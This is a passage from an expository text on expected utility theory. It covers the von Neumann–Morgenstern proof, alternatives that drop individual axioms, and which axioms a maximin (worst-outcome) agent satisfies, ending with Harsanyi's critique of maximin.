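Suppose an agent obeys the four axioms. There are finitely many outcomes, so completeness and transitivity guarantee a best outcome b and a worst outcome w. Let S(p) be the *standard lottery* that gives b with probability p and w otherwise. The proof matches every lottery with a standard lottery that the agent likes equally well, and compares the standard lotteries by their chance of b. If the agent is indifferent between b and w, it is indifferent between all lotteries and a constant u represents its preferences, so we can assume that b ≻ w.

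We first show that a higher chance of b is always better, a property called *monotonicity*. By independence, mixing both sides of b ≻ w with w gives S(p) ≻ w for any p above zero. The lottery S(0.6) is a mixture of S(0.8), with weight three quarters, and w, with weight one quarter. Replacing that w with S(0.8) turns the mixture into S(0.8). Since S(0.8) ≻ w, independence makes this replacement an improvement, so S(0.8) ≻ S(0.6). The same argument works for any p greater than q, with weights q/p and 1 − q/p. The textbook *Game Theory* (2015) lists monotonicity as a separate axiom, but it follows from the strict form of independence.

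The next step, *calibration*, gives each outcome its utility. Take an outcome x worse than b and better than w. By monotonicity there is a lowest probability t above which every standard lottery beats x. We can rule out a strict preference between S(t) and x in either direction:

- If S(t) ≻ x, then by continuity some mixture of S(t) and w also beats x. That mixture is a standard lottery with a chance of b below t, which contradicts the choice of t.
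- If x ≻ S(t), then by continuity some mixture of b and S(t) is still worse than x. That mixture is a standard lottery with a chance of b above t, and all of those beat x.

By completeness, therefore, S(t) ~ x. Monotonicity ensures that S(t) is the only standard lottery that ties with x, so we can define u(x) as t. We also set u(b) = 1 and u(w) = 0, and assign 1 to any outcome that ties with b and 0 to any that ties with w.

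To use these numbers inside lotteries, we need *substitution*, the principle that if A ~ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ~ pB + (1 − p)C. The independence axiom covers only strict preference, but Fishburn shows that substitution follows from the four axioms together. Suppose that A ~ B but the mixture with B is better than the mixture with A, and that C is worse than both A and B. By continuity, the mixture with B would stay better if we added a little more C to it. Adding C amounts to replacing B with a lottery B′ that is partly B and partly C. But B′ is worse than B and therefore worse than A, so by independence the mixture with B′ is worse than the mixture with A, which is a contradiction.

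If C is better than both A and B, we instead add a little more C to its mixture with A. If the agent is indifferent between C and each of A and B, it is also indifferent between C and every mixture of A and B. A mixture M can't be better than both of its ingredients. If it were, replacing each ingredient in turn with M would improve the mixture both times, but the result would be M again, so M would be better than itself.

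The *reduction* to a single probability is now short. Take any lottery L and replace each outcome x in it with the standard lottery S(u(x)). By substitution, the agent is indifferent to each replacement. The result contains only b and w, and its total chance of b is

Σ L(x) · u(x).

So the agent is indifferent between L and the standard lottery whose chance of b is L's expected utility. By transitivity and monotonicity, the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility.

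*Uniqueness* comes from the same calibration. If v also represents the agent's preferences as expected utility, then v must give x and S(u(x)) the same value:

v(x) = u(x) · v(b) + (1 − u(x)) · v(w) = (v(b) − v(w)) · u(x) + v(w).

This has the form a·u + b, with v(b) − v(w) as the positive multiplier and v(w) as the constant.

Fishburn's full proof needs no best or worst outcome, so it also covers infinite sets of outcomes when each lottery has finitely many prizes. Lotteries with infinitely many prizes need a further condition. One such condition, given in lecture slides from the University of Helsinki, is that if every prize in a lottery is at least as good as B, then so is the lottery.

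### From three holidays to a ranking

In the earlier holiday example, the agent was indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 75% chance of Cardiff and a 25% chance of Amsterdam. With Cardiff as b and Amsterdam as w, this indifference sets u(Bangkok) at 0.75. We can use this value to rank two lotteries that the agent has never considered.

| Lottery | Cardiff | Bangkok | Amsterdam | Equivalent chance of Cardiff |
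|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.575 |
| Middle | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.65 |

The agent must prefer Middle. If the answer about Bangkok had put its utility below 0.6, Spread would have been better. At exactly 0.6, the two lotteries tie.

The number 0.75 need not measure how much the agent would enjoy Bangkok. Daniel Bernoulli, who proposed maximising expected utility in 1738, thought of utility as the value a person puts on wealth, without reference to risk. Fishburn contrasts this view with von Neumann and Morgenstern's by looking for the sum of money halfway in utility between $0 and $100. For Bernoulli, it is the sum x for which the person prefers $100 to x as strongly as x to $0. For von Neumann and Morgenstern, it is the sum the person likes exactly as much as an even chance of $0 or $100. Someone who dislikes gambling might name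 a lower sum under the second definition than under the first.

### The probability triangle

With three outcomes, we can draw every lottery as a point in a right-angled triangle. The horizontal distance from the right angle is the chance of Amsterdam, and the vertical distance is the chance of Cardiff. Bangkok gets the remaining probability, so Bangkok for certain is at the right angle, Amsterdam for certain is at the far end of the base, and Cardiff for certain is at the top. Spread is at (0.4, 0.5) and Middle is at (0.2, 0.2).

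If Amsterdam has utility 0, Bangkok m and Cardiff 1, an expected-utility maximiser is indifferent along lines with slope m/(1 − m). For m = 0.75 the slope is 3, so three extra percentage points of Cardiff make up for one extra point of Amsterdam, with all four points coming from Bangkok. The slope is the same throughout the triangle, so the indifference lines are straight and parallel. A steeper slope means a more cautious agent, who needs more Cardiff to accept the same extra risk of Amsterdam.

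The axioms explain why the indifference curves are parallel straight lines. Completeness and transitivity ensure that every point lies on some indifference curve and that different curves never cross. If A ~ B, then by substitution any mixture of the two is also indifferent to them. These mixtures are the points on the segment between A and B, so the curves are straight. Mixing A and B with the same C, in the same proportion, shrinks the segment towards C without turning it. By substitution, the new endpoints are also indifferent to each other, so the lines are parallel.

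We can also use the triangle to elicit the agent's preferences. The indifference line through Bangkok meets the opposite side at a 75% chance of Cardiff and a 25% chance of Amsterdam. Once we find that point, we know the slope of every other indifference line, and so the agent's ranking of every lottery in the triangle.

### Without continuity

Suppose the possible outcomes are winning $2, winning $1 and dying. An agent compares lotteries by their probability of death and considers expected winnings only if those probabilities are equal. It prefers $2 to $1 and $1 to death, but it also prefers $1 for certain to any mixture of $2 and death, however unlikely death is, which violates continuity. Independence still holds, because mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery shrinks the differences in probability of death and expected winnings but doesn't reverse or eliminate them.

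This agent has a *lexicographic* expected utility, which is a list of utility functions u₁, u₂ and so on. The agent ranks lotteries by their expected u₁ and uses the expected u₂ only to break ties. Hausner proved in 1954 that any agent who obeys the other axioms can be represented this way. Since the proof of substitution above used continuity, Hausner had to assume substitution separately. Fishburn explains that with finitely many outcomes, the agent needs fewer utility functions than there are outcomes, so three outcomes require at most two.

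Continuity therefore lets a single number rank the lotteries. Without it, the agent may still take averages, but it may have several that it won't trade against each other. In the triangle for $2, $1 and death, no two lotteries tie, so there are no indifference lines. No real-valued score exists either, for the same reason as with leximin: each probability of death below 1 would need its own separate interval of scores.

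### Without independence

If we drop independence but keep completeness, transitivity and a strong enough form of continuity, we can still represent the agent's preferences with a numerical score V. But V needn't be an average, so the indifference curves in the triangle can bend, or be steeper in some places than in others.

Some theories restrict V. Machina (1982) assumed that V is *smooth*, meaning that it is close to an average for small changes around any given lottery. The agent then behaves almost like an expected-utility maximiser when it compares similar lotteries, but its utility function may change from one part of the triangle to another. Other theories require only that a mixture of two lotteries never ranks above both or below both. Fishburn examines axioms of this kind, which keep the indifference lines straight but let them fan out. *Pure Risk* (2026) keeps independence only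 in some cases. It divides outcomes into domains that depend on the agent's preferences. The agent is an expected-utility maximiser for lotteries within one domain, and a separate independence axiom covers mixtures that change only how much probability each domain gets.

A further family of theories, which began with Quiggin in 1982, comes close to maximin. List a lottery's outcomes from worst to best as x₁, x₂ and so on. The score starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each step up, weighted by a function t of the chance of getting at least that far:

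V = u(x₁) + Σ (u(xⱼ) − u(xⱼ₋₁)) · t(chance of xⱼ or better),

with the sum starting at j = 2. If t leaves probabilities unchanged, V is expected utility. If t squares them, an even chance of $0 or $100 scores 25 instead of 50, taking utility to be dollars. If t raises them to the tenth power, the score is about 0.1. As the power increases, the score of any given lottery approaches the utility of its worst outcome. An agent can therefore be nearly as pessimistic as the worst-outcome agent and still have complete, transitive and continuous preferences. Among the four axioms, independence is the one that rules out this much pessimism about probabilities.

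### Without completeness

Aumann showed in 1962 that an agent with gaps in its preferences can still have a limited kind of utility function. If the agent strictly prefers A to B, A has the higher expected utility. But A may also have the higher expected utility when the agent has no preference between them, so we can't tell from the function where the gaps are.

A set of utility functions can record the gaps as well. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved in 2004 that if an agent obeys transitivity, independence and a suitable form of continuity, there is a set of utility functions such that

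A ≽ B exactly when A's expected utility is at least as high as B's under every function in the set.

If some utility functions in the set rank two options in opposite orders, the agent has a preferential gap between those options, meaning that it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent. Such a set represents John and David's joint preferences over pizza if each of them maximises expected utility and together they weakly prefer one option to another exactly when both of them do individually. Completeness reduces the set to one utility function, apart from the choice of zero point and unit.

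Jensen's form of continuity is too strong for such agents. Suppose A gives John a utility of 2 and David a utility of 1, B gives both of them 1, and C gives both of them 0. As a pair, they strictly prefer A to B and B to C. But any chance of C brings David's expected utility below 1, so the pair does not prefer any mixture of A and C to B. Dubra and his co-authors instead require that if two sequences of lotteries, Aₙ and Bₙ, converge to A and B, and Aₙ ≽ Bₙ at every step, then A ≽ B.

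*Completeness and Transitivity of Preferences on Mixture Sets* (2018) proves that two standard continuity conditions, combined with a weak form of transitivity, imply completeness for any agent with at least one strict preference. Someone who defends incomplete preferences therefore has to be careful about which continuity axiom to accept.

*Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) describes what remains when we drop both completeness and continuity. A transitive agent who satisfies independence in both directions still ranks lotteries by an expectation, but the expectation is a vector, and some pairs of vectors may have no ranking.

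### Without transitivity

In *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, Hara, Ok and Riella (2019) kept independence and worked out what happens when the other axioms are dropped, one at a time or together. They state independence in both directions, so that A ≽ B holds exactly when mixing A with a third lottery is at least as good as mixing B with that lottery in the same proportion.

One kind of non-transitive agent weakly prefers A to B when *at least one* utility function in its set ranks A at least as high as B. Hara and colleagues give an example with prizes between 0 and 1 and two main utility functions, x and x². The options are 0.5 for certain, 0.6 for certain, and an even chance of 0 or 1. The function x ranks the gamble level with 0.5, and x² ranks it above both sure prizes. The agent is therefore indifferent between 0.5 and the gamble. It is also indifferent between the gamble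 and 0.6, because x ranks 0.6 higher and x² ranks the gamble higher. Yet it strictly prefers 0.6 to 0.5, because every function ranks 0.6 higher. This is the same pattern as with the cups of coffee, but here it comes from a conflict between two attitudes to risk.

Without transitivity, an agent can also prefer one lottery to another but put a lower price on it. Fishburn asked several groups about a 90% chance of $30 and a 30% chance of $100. Most people preferred the 90% chance of $30, but would sell it for about $25 and wanted about $27 for the other lottery. Fishburn derived a cycle of strict preferences from this pattern by assuming that people strictly prefer a lottery to any sum slightly below its selling price. Hara and colleagues found that the pattern doesn't require a cycle. If the agent is indifferent between a lottery and a range of sums, its preferences can fit the pattern and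 still be complete, continuous, free of strict cycles and consistent with independence.

### Independence alone

If we assume independence and nothing else, except that every lottery is at least as good as itself, the agent still has a kind of expected-utility representation. It needs several *sets* of utility functions:

A ≽ B exactly when every set contains some u for which A's expected utility is at least as high as B's.

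Hara and colleagues compare the sets of utility functions to coalitions inside the agent, each of which can block A ≽ B if all its members rank B above A. If one coalition contains u₁ and u₂ and another contains only u₃, then A ≽ B requires that u₃ and at least one of u₁ and u₂ rank A at least as high as B. If we add completeness, the coalitions can be chosen so that any two share a member. If we add continuity and transitivity instead, each coalition can have a single member, which gives the representation of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok. With all four axioms, one coalition with one member is enough.

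For a continuous agent the condition becomes

min over sets 𝒰 of max over u in 𝒰 of (U_u(A) − U_u(B)) ≥ 0,

where U_u(A) is A's expected utility under u. There is an equivalent version with the maximum and minimum in the opposite order, where A ≽ B if all the members of some coalition agree. These formulas look like maximin, but the agent they describe is very different. Its minimum is over sets of utility functions, and each function still averages over outcomes, good and bad. The formula also compares two lotteries directly and needn't give either of them a score. A worst-outcome agent has one utility function, scores each lottery separately, and takes the minimum over what might happen.

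The difference matters for independence. If we mix A and B with the same C, leaving probability p on A or B, Hara and colleagues' formula subtracts one mixture's expected utility from the other's under the same u. C's contribution cancels before the agent takes any minimum, and the remaining difference is p times what it was, so the ranking stays the same. A worst-outcome agent takes the minimum first, so C's outcomes enter both mixtures' scores, and a bad enough outcome in C determines both.

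## Which axioms hold for an agent who ranks lotteries by their worst outcome

Rubinstein (2006) remarks in *Lecture Notes in Microeconomic Theory* that computer scientists often prefer one algorithm to another because it does better in the worst case, however unlikely that case is. The worst-outcome agent compares lotteries in the same way. Three outcomes are enough to test this agent against the axioms: 0, 1 and 2, with higher numbers better. A lottery's score W is the worst outcome it could give, however unlikely, so W is 2 only if the lottery gives 2 for certain.

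We can draw lotteries over the outcomes 0, 1 and 2 as points in the probability triangle, with the chance of 0 along the base and the chance of 2 up the vertical side. A maximin agent scores the top corner 2, the rest of the vertical side 1, and every other point 0. An expected-utility maximiser would have parallel indifference lines here, but the maximin agent is indifferent between all points off the vertical side.

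Nearly all the results below follow from one fact. For any p strictly between 0 and 1,

W(pA + (1 − p)C) = min(W(A), W(C)).

The mixture can yield exactly the outcomes that A or C can yield, so its worst outcome is the worse of their two worst outcomes for any probability p strictly between 0 and 1.

Completeness and transitivity hold because W is a real number. The agent also obeys the reduction of compound lotteries, the assumption that only the final probabilities matter, which the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists as a fifth axiom. Suppose a fair coin decides between a lottery with an even chance of 2 or 1 and a lottery that gives 2 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. If the agent multiplies out the probabilities, it finds a 12.5% chance of 0, so the score is 0. If it instead replaces the two lotteries with their worst outcomes, 1 and 0, and takes the lower, it also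 gets 0. The two methods always agree, by the mixture fact.

### Continuity fails in one direction

When A ≻ B ≻ C, Jensen's continuity axiom requires some mixture of A and C to be better than B and another to be worse. For a maximin agent, every such mixture has the same worst outcome as C, however likely A is. Every mixture is therefore worse than B, so the agent violates the axiom.

The maximin agent violates continuity for every A, B and C ranked in that order, even if the differences between them are small. The agent who minimises the chance of death before considering its winnings violates continuity only when the three lotteries differ in their chance of death. When they have the same chance, it trades off the winnings in the usual way.

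Other versions of continuity also fail, but not always in the same situations. Osborne and Rubinstein require some mixture of A and C to tie with B, a condition often called *solvability*. Here every mixture of 2 and 0 scores 0 unless 2 is certain, in which case it scores 2, so none of them ties with 1.

With only two outcomes, say 0 and 2, solvability and Jensen's axiom can't fail, because every lottery's worst outcome is either 0 or 2, so no three lotteries can be strictly ranked. Rubinstein uses a stronger condition, which requires that if A ≻ B, every lottery close enough to A is better than every lottery close enough to B. The maximin agent violates this condition even with two outcomes. It prefers a sure 2 to an even chance of 2 or 0, but there are lotteries arbitrarily close to the sure 2 that have a tiny chance of 0, and the agent ranks these equal to the even chance.

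*Mixture continuity* also fails with two outcomes. For any lotteries A, B and C, it requires two sets of probabilities to be closed, meaning that each set contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members:

- the set of p for which pA + (1 − p)C ≽ B
- the set of p for which B ≽ pA + (1 − p)C

Maximin violates mixture continuity. Let A be a sure 2, B a sure 1 and C a sure 0, and let the mixture give A with probability p and C otherwise. The mixture is at least as good as B only when p = 1, and the set containing only that value is closed. B is at least as good as the mixture for every p below 1. That set isn't closed, because the sequence 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on stays inside it but its limit, 1, is outside. Mixture continuity also fails when the only outcomes are 2 and 0. If B is instead an even chance of 2 or 0, it is still at least as good as the mixture for every p below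 1 but not for p = 1.

The upper set, the values of p for which the mixture is at least as good as B, is closed for any three lotteries. If the worse of W(A) and W(C) is at least W(B), the set contains every p. Otherwise it contains no p except possibly 0 or 1. The rank of a sequence of lotteries can therefore jump up at the limit, when the chance of a bad outcome disappears, but it can't jump down.

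### Which versions of independence survive

Writers state independence in several ways. An expected-utility maximiser satisfies them all, but an agent who ranks lotteries by their worst outcome satisfies only some.

A maximin agent obeys independence when it is stated with *weak preference*: if A ≽ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C. This is because if W(A) is at least W(B), then the smaller of W(A) and W(C) is at least the smaller of W(B) and W(C). Substitution, the *indifference* version, therefore holds as well. If A ~ B, the agent is also indifferent between their mixtures with C.

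The strict version of independence, which is Jensen's axiom, fails. The agent prefers a sure 2 to a sure 1, but is indifferent between an even chance of 2 or 0 and an even chance of 1 or 0, because both score 0. In general, when A and B are each mixed with C, a strict preference for A over B disappears exactly when C's worst outcome is no better than B's. Mixing the sure 2 and the sure 1 each with another sure 2 preserves the preference, because the scores are still 2 and 1.

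The *two-way* version adds the converse of the weak-preference version. A maximin agent violates this converse in the same example, because the agent ranks the mixture of 1 and 0 at least as high as the mixture of 2 and 0, but does not rank 1 at least as high as 2.

For an agent who ranks lotteries by their worst outcome, mixing two lotteries with a third can turn a strict preference into a tie but never reverses it. Ozbek (2023), in *Expected utility, independence, and continuity*, points out that for complete preferences, the weak-preference version of independence is equivalent to a rule about strict preferences. The rule says that if the mixture with A is strictly better than the mixture with B, then A is strictly better than B. A worst-outcome agent obeys it.

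*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* states independence in the one-way, weak-preference form. The maximin agent satisfies this form but violates Jensen's. To guarantee expected utility, the weak-preference form must be combined with an axiom stronger than Jensen's continuity. When the only outcomes are 0 and 2, for example, the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, satisfy weak-preference independence, and can't violate Jensen's continuity. Yet the agent prefers 2 to 0 and is indifferent between 0 and an even chance of the two, whereas an expected-utility maximiser who preferred 2 to 0 would also prefer the even chance to 0.

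### Herstein and Milnor's axioms

In 1953 the mathematicians I. N. Herstein and John Milnor found a set of axioms in which the indifference version of independence is enough. Qin and Shubik (2015) restate it in *A note on uncertainty and perception concerning measurable utility*:

- The agent's preferences are complete and transitive.
- They satisfy mixture continuity.
- If A ~ B, then an even chance of A or C ties with an even chance of B or C.

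Reduction isn't on the list because the definition of a mixture already contains it. If we mix a with b and then mix the result with b again, the definition makes this the same object as a single mixture of a and b with the probabilities multiplied out:

λ[μa + (1 − μ)b] + (1 − λ)b = λμa + (1 − λμ)b.

Herstein and Milnor proved that preferences satisfy the three axioms if and only if some score represents them and gives every mixture the weighted average of its parts' scores. For lotteries over finitely many outcomes, that is expected utility. In the lecture note *Expected Utility*, Denti (2015) writes that they aimed to state continuity using only mixtures, without separately defining when two lotteries are close. He adds that their independence axiom is much weaker than the usual two-way one, which makes the theorem much harder to prove.

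The worst-outcome agent satisfies their ordering and independence axioms and violates only mixture continuity. Under Jensen's axioms, the same preferences violate both continuity and independence.

Ozbek describes the two theorems as a trade-off, in which a stronger continuity axiom allows a weaker independence axiom. He also proves a theorem that goes further in the opposite direction from Herstein and Milnor's. It splits independence into two conditions and pairs them with a very weak form of continuity:

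- *Scale independence*: mixing two lotteries with the worst outcome, in the same proportion, preserves both strict preference and indifference.
- *Betweenness*: if A ≻ B, every mixture of the two ranks strictly between them, and if A ~ B, every mixture ties with both.
- *Weak continuity*: for any two outcomes above the worst, some pair of tied lotteries, using only those outcomes and the worst one, trades a higher chance of one for a lower chance of the other.

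Our agent satisfies weak continuity, since an even chance of 1 or 0 ties with an even chance of 2 or 0. But mixing 2 and 1 with 0 removes the preference between them, so scale independence fails. Betweenness fails because a mixture of 2 and 1 is no better than 1. On this list, then, the continuity axiom holds and the independence axioms fail. (Ozbek also assumes at the outset that any lottery with some chance of a middling outcome is strictly better than the worst outcome and strictly worse than the best. The agent violates this too, but betweenness would imply it anyway.)

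The claim that maximin violates continuity, or independence, therefore means little without a specified list of axioms. For the same reason, a defence of maximin that rejects one axiom as unreasonable may work against one theorem but not another.

### Dominance

Stochastic dominance compares lotteries using only the order of their outcomes. Lottery A *dominates* lottery B if, for each outcome x, A's chance of x or something better is at least as high as B's. The dominance is strict if A's chance is higher for at least one x.

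If lottery A dominates lottery B, the agent weakly prefers A. B is certain to yield its worst outcome or better, so A is also certain to yield B's worst outcome or better. A's worst outcome is therefore at least as good as B's.

A maximin agent doesn't always strictly prefer a lottery that strictly dominates another. For example, the agent is indifferent between a 99% chance of 2 and a 1% chance of 2 if both lotteries otherwise give 0. This violates monotonicity, which follows from strict independence.

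The agent does satisfy two weaker dominance principles discussed in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023). *Outcome Dominance* requires a strict preference for A over B if every possible outcome of A is better than every possible outcome of B. A's worst outcome is then better than B's worst, so the agent complies. *Negative Dominance* allows a strict preference for A over B only if some possible outcome of A is better than some possible outcome of B. The agent strictly prefers A only when W(A) > W(B), so the two worst outcomes are such a pair.

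| Condition | Worst-outcome agent | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Holds | W is a real number |
| Transitivity | Holds | W is a real number |
| Reduction | Holds | The worst of the worst outcomes is the worst outcome overall |
| Continuity: some mixture of 2 and 0 is worse than 1 | Holds | Every such mixture scores 0 |
| Continuity: some mixture of 2 and 0 is better than 1 | Fails | Every such mixture scores 0 |
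| Solvability | Fails | No mixture of 2 and 0 ties with 1 |
| Mixture continuity | Fails | 1 is better than every mixture of 2 and 0, but not than their limit, a sure 2 |
| Independence, weak preference | Holds | Taking a minimum with the same number can't reverse an order |
| Independence, indifference (including Herstein and Milnor's) | Holds | Equal scores stay equal |
| Independence, strict | Fails | 2 ≻ 1, but mixing both with 0 makes them tie |
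| Independence, two-way | Fails | The same tie |
| Betweenness | Fails | An even chance of 2 or 1 ties with 1 |
| Weak stochastic dominance | Holds | A dominant lottery can't have a lower worst outcome |
| Strict stochastic dominance | Fails | A 99% chance of 2 ties with a 1% chance, with 0 otherwise |

### No utility function fits

Since expected-utility maximisers satisfy every condition in the table, a single failure shows that the agent isn't one. We can also see this directly. Suppose some utility function u reproduced the agent's ranking. The agent prefers 2 to 1, so u(2) > u(1). It is also indifferent between an even chance of 2 or 0 and an even chance of 1 or 0, so

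½u(2) + ½u(0) = ½u(1) + ½u(0).

This gives u(2) = u(1), a contradiction. The proof uses only the agent's preferences, not the formula for W, so rescaling W can't remove the contradiction.

One might suspect that the trouble comes entirely from ties, and that a less indifferent agent would escape. But there is another proof that uses only strict preferences. The agent prefers a sure 1 to any gamble that gives 0 with probability p and 2 otherwise, as long as p is above zero. So for every such p,

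u(1) > p·u(0) + (1 − p)·u(2).

As p shrinks towards zero, the right-hand side approaches u(2), so u(1) is at least u(2), again a contradiction. The same contradiction arises for any agent that keeps maximin's strict preferences, however it breaks ties.

Osborne and Rubinstein mention a variant that, when two lotteries share the same worst outcome, prefers the one where that outcome is less likely. This agent does prefer a 99% chance of 2 to a 1% chance of 2. But it is still indifferent between an even chance of 2 or 0 and an even chance of 1 or 0, because both give 0 with probability one half, so it still violates strict independence and strict dominance.

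In *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization*, Lehmann concludes from ties like this that any genuine maximin rule violates independence. This is true of rules that consider only the probability of the worst outcome, but an agent can also minimise the chance of 0 first and, if that is equal, minimise the chance of 1. This agent still has all of maximin's strict preferences. Like the agent who minimised the chance of death first, it has a lexicographic expected utility, so continuity is the only one of Jensen's axioms it violates. Whether it counts as a maximin agent is partly a matter of definition, but maximin clearly violates independence because of its indifferences, not its strict preferences.

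*A Combination of Expected Utility and Maxmin Decision Criteria* gives axioms for a different compromise, a rule that increases with both the expected utility and the minimum utility of a lottery. Suppose an agent gives the expectation a weight of three quarters and the minimum a weight of one quarter, and the outcomes have utilities 0, 1 and 2. A gamble between 2 and 0 then scores 1.5 times the chance of 2, so the agent prefers it to a sure 1 when the chance of 0 is below one third. The rule satisfies strict dominance, because the expectation breaks ties between lotteries with the same minimum. But the score still jumps at certainty. As the chance of 0 shrinks, the gamble's score approaches 1.5, while a sure 2 scores 2. No gamble between 2 and 0 can therefore match a lottery that gives 2 with probability 0.8 and 1 otherwise, which scores 1.6.

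### Maximin as a limit of extreme risk aversion

Although no utility function reproduces maximin, some come close. Let

u(x) = −exp(−10x).

The utilities of 0, 1 and 2 are then −1, about −0.000045 and about −0.000000002, so almost all of the difference in utility lies between 0 and 1. An agent with these utilities prefers a sure 1 to a gamble between 2 and 0 unless the chance of 0 is below about 0.000045, or one in 22,000.

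If we replace the 10 with any positive number k, the gamble ties with the sure 1 when the chance of 0 is 1/(1 + eᵏ).

| k | Chance of 0 at which the agent is indifferent |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | Close to 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 0.000045 |
| 20 | 0.000000002 |

At the top of the table, the agent behaves almost as if it were maximising the expected number. Further down, it becomes more risk-averse, but it still satisfies continuity because it will always accept a small enough chance of 0, whereas a worst-outcome agent would reject any chance of 0.

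To compare lotteries on the original scale, we can ask which sure outcome each lottery is worth to the agent. For the utility function −exp(−kx), the answer is

Mₖ(L) = −(1/k) · ln Σ L(x) · exp(−kx).

Economists and engineers call this quantity the *entropic risk measure*. In *Approximation of risk-averse optimal feedback control* (2025), where the outcomes are costs, it tends to the expected cost as the parameter approaches zero and to the highest possible cost as the parameter grows.

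For a lottery with finitely many outcomes, the limit is easy to prove. Let w be the worst outcome and π its probability. The sum in the formula is at least π · exp(−kw), since that is one of its terms, and at most exp(−kw), since no outcome is worse than w. Therefore

w ≤ Mₖ(L) ≤ w + (1/k) · ln(1/π).

As k grows, the lottery's value approaches that of its worst outcome. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) proves the corresponding limit for random payoffs and stresses that outcomes with probability zero don't count. One of its games could go on forever and yield nothing, but the pessimist ignores this outcome because its probability is zero.

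Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini (2025), in *Finding equilibria*, compare a sure $1 with a 1/40 chance of $40, which has the same expected value. By the formula, the gamble is worth about 83 cents when k is 0.01, 25 cents when k is 0.1 and 2.5 cents when k is 1. Its value approaches zero as k grows, and would do so even if the prize were a million dollars. Brice and colleagues call an agent at this limit an *extreme pessimist*, and suggest it as a model of safety-critical systems in which any positive probability of failure is unacceptable.

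They also had a computational reason to study it. In games where each player uses the entropic measure, no algorithm can decide in every case whether an equilibrium exists with payoffs in given ranges. An algorithm can decide this if every player is an extreme pessimist or an extreme optimist (who looks only at the best possible outcome). These players' evaluations depend on which outcomes are possible, not on their exact probabilities.

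The required size of k depends on the lotteries. With k at 10 and a one-in-a-million chance of 0, the gamble between 2 and 0 is worth about 1.38, so the agent prefers it to a sure 1. For any finite list of lotteries, a large enough k reproduces all the strict preferences of maximin. No single k does so for every lottery, because the chance of the worst outcome can be arbitrarily small.

No value of k reproduces the ties. An agent with k = 10 values an even chance of 2 or 0 at about 0.0693, and an even chance of 1 or 0 at about 0.0000045 less. It strictly prefers the gamble with the better prize, as independence requires, and would do so for any k. As k grows, the difference in value shrinks to zero, so an agent who ranks gambles by the limiting values is indifferent between the two. A series of agents who all satisfy strict independence can therefore approach one who doesn't. The limit of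 their preferences, rather than their values, is the agent who minimises the chance of 0 and then the chance of 1.

Lehmann reaches a version of maximin by making the differences in utility infinitely large from the start. Let ε be an infinitesimal, a positive quantity smaller than every ordinary positive number. The outcomes 0, 1 and 2 can then have utilities −1, −ε and −ε², which are the exponential utilities with exp(−k) replaced by ε. Lehmann treats two expected utilities as equal if the difference between them is infinitesimal compared with their size. An even chance of 2 or 0 and an even chance of 1 or 0 both have an expected utility infinitesimally close to −½, so they tie. This gives the variant of maximin that considers the worst outcome and then its probability.

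The exponential agent also needs distances between outcomes, which maximin does not. Suppose we relabel the middle outcome as 0.1 instead of 1. The order is the same, so the worst-outcome agent still refuses any chance of 0 in exchange for a chance of 2. But with k at 10, the exponential agent now accepts the gamble whenever the chance of 0 is below about 37%. We would have to raise k to 100 to restore the old threshold.

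## Is continuity a requirement of rationality?

A maximin agent won't trade a sure 1 for a gamble between 2 and 0, however unlikely 0 is. This violates continuity, but the violation counts against the agent only if rationality requires continuity. Many people who reject maximin doubt that it does.

### A penny and a small risk of death

Most people would rather have an extra penny than not, and would much rather go without it than die. By continuity, some chance of death is so small that they should accept it for the penny. Luce and Raiffa discussed a case of this kind in 1957. Many people find the conclusion hard to believe. They think some outcome is so bad that no chance of a slight improvement is worth any risk of it, a view Stefánsson (2021) calls the *anti-continuity judgement* in *Continuity and catastrophic risk*.

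The usual reply is that people take such risks all the time. Someone who has just crossed a street and notices a £5 note they dropped on the other side will often go back for it, even though a car might kill them. *Value and Unacceptable Risk* (Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, 2005) answers that this shows at most that taking the risk is reasonable. For continuity to be a requirement of rationality, refusing the risk must be unreasonable. Stefánsson also notes that the person crossing may not even think of the danger.

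A better reply appeals to the long run. Suppose someone refuses, a million times, to take a one-in-a-trillion risk of death for a dollar. They forgo a million dollars to avoid a total risk of about one in a million. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz respond that a single refusal can be reasonable even if a policy of refusing isn't. That may be so, but these choices are so common in everyday life that few of them are isolated.

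### Harsanyi's two jobs

The economist John Harsanyi used an example with more at stake in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), which criticises John Rawls's theory of justice. In Rawls's theory, people use maximin to choose the principles of their society without knowing what position they will have in it. Harsanyi imagines a New Yorker who is offered a tedious, badly paid job in New York and an excellent job in Chicago. The Chicago job starts the next day, so the New Yorker would have to fly there to take it.

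| Choice | The plane crashes | The plane doesn't crash |
|---|---|---|
| New York job | Poor job, alive | Poor job, alive |
| Chicago job | Dead | Excellent job, alive |

Maximin recommends the New York job no matter how unlikely a crash is or how much better the other job is. Harsanyi considers this highly irrational, and adds that anyone who took maximin seriously could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

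He attributes the problem to a violation of continuity, which he takes to require that behaviour not depend entirely on a very unlikely misfortune, regardless of how unlikely it is. The example does have the structure of a continuity violation, because the excellent job is better than the poor one and the poor one is better than death, yet no gamble between the excellent job and death beats the poor job. An agent who first minimises the chance of death and only then considers the job also stays in New York and obeys independence, so the choice doesn't require violating that axiom. An expected-utility maximiser who gives death a utility of 0, the poor job 0.9999 and the excellent job 1 would fly if the chance of a crash were below one in 10,000.

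Harsanyi assumes that the New Yorker has no chance of dying in the near future from any other cause. Without this assumption, death is the worst outcome of both jobs, and a worst-outcome agent is indifferent between them. The same is true of the choice between crossing the street and staying at home, since people also die at home. The rule may therefore give no guidance when applied literally to real choices, so dropping Harsanyi's assumption does not help to defend it.

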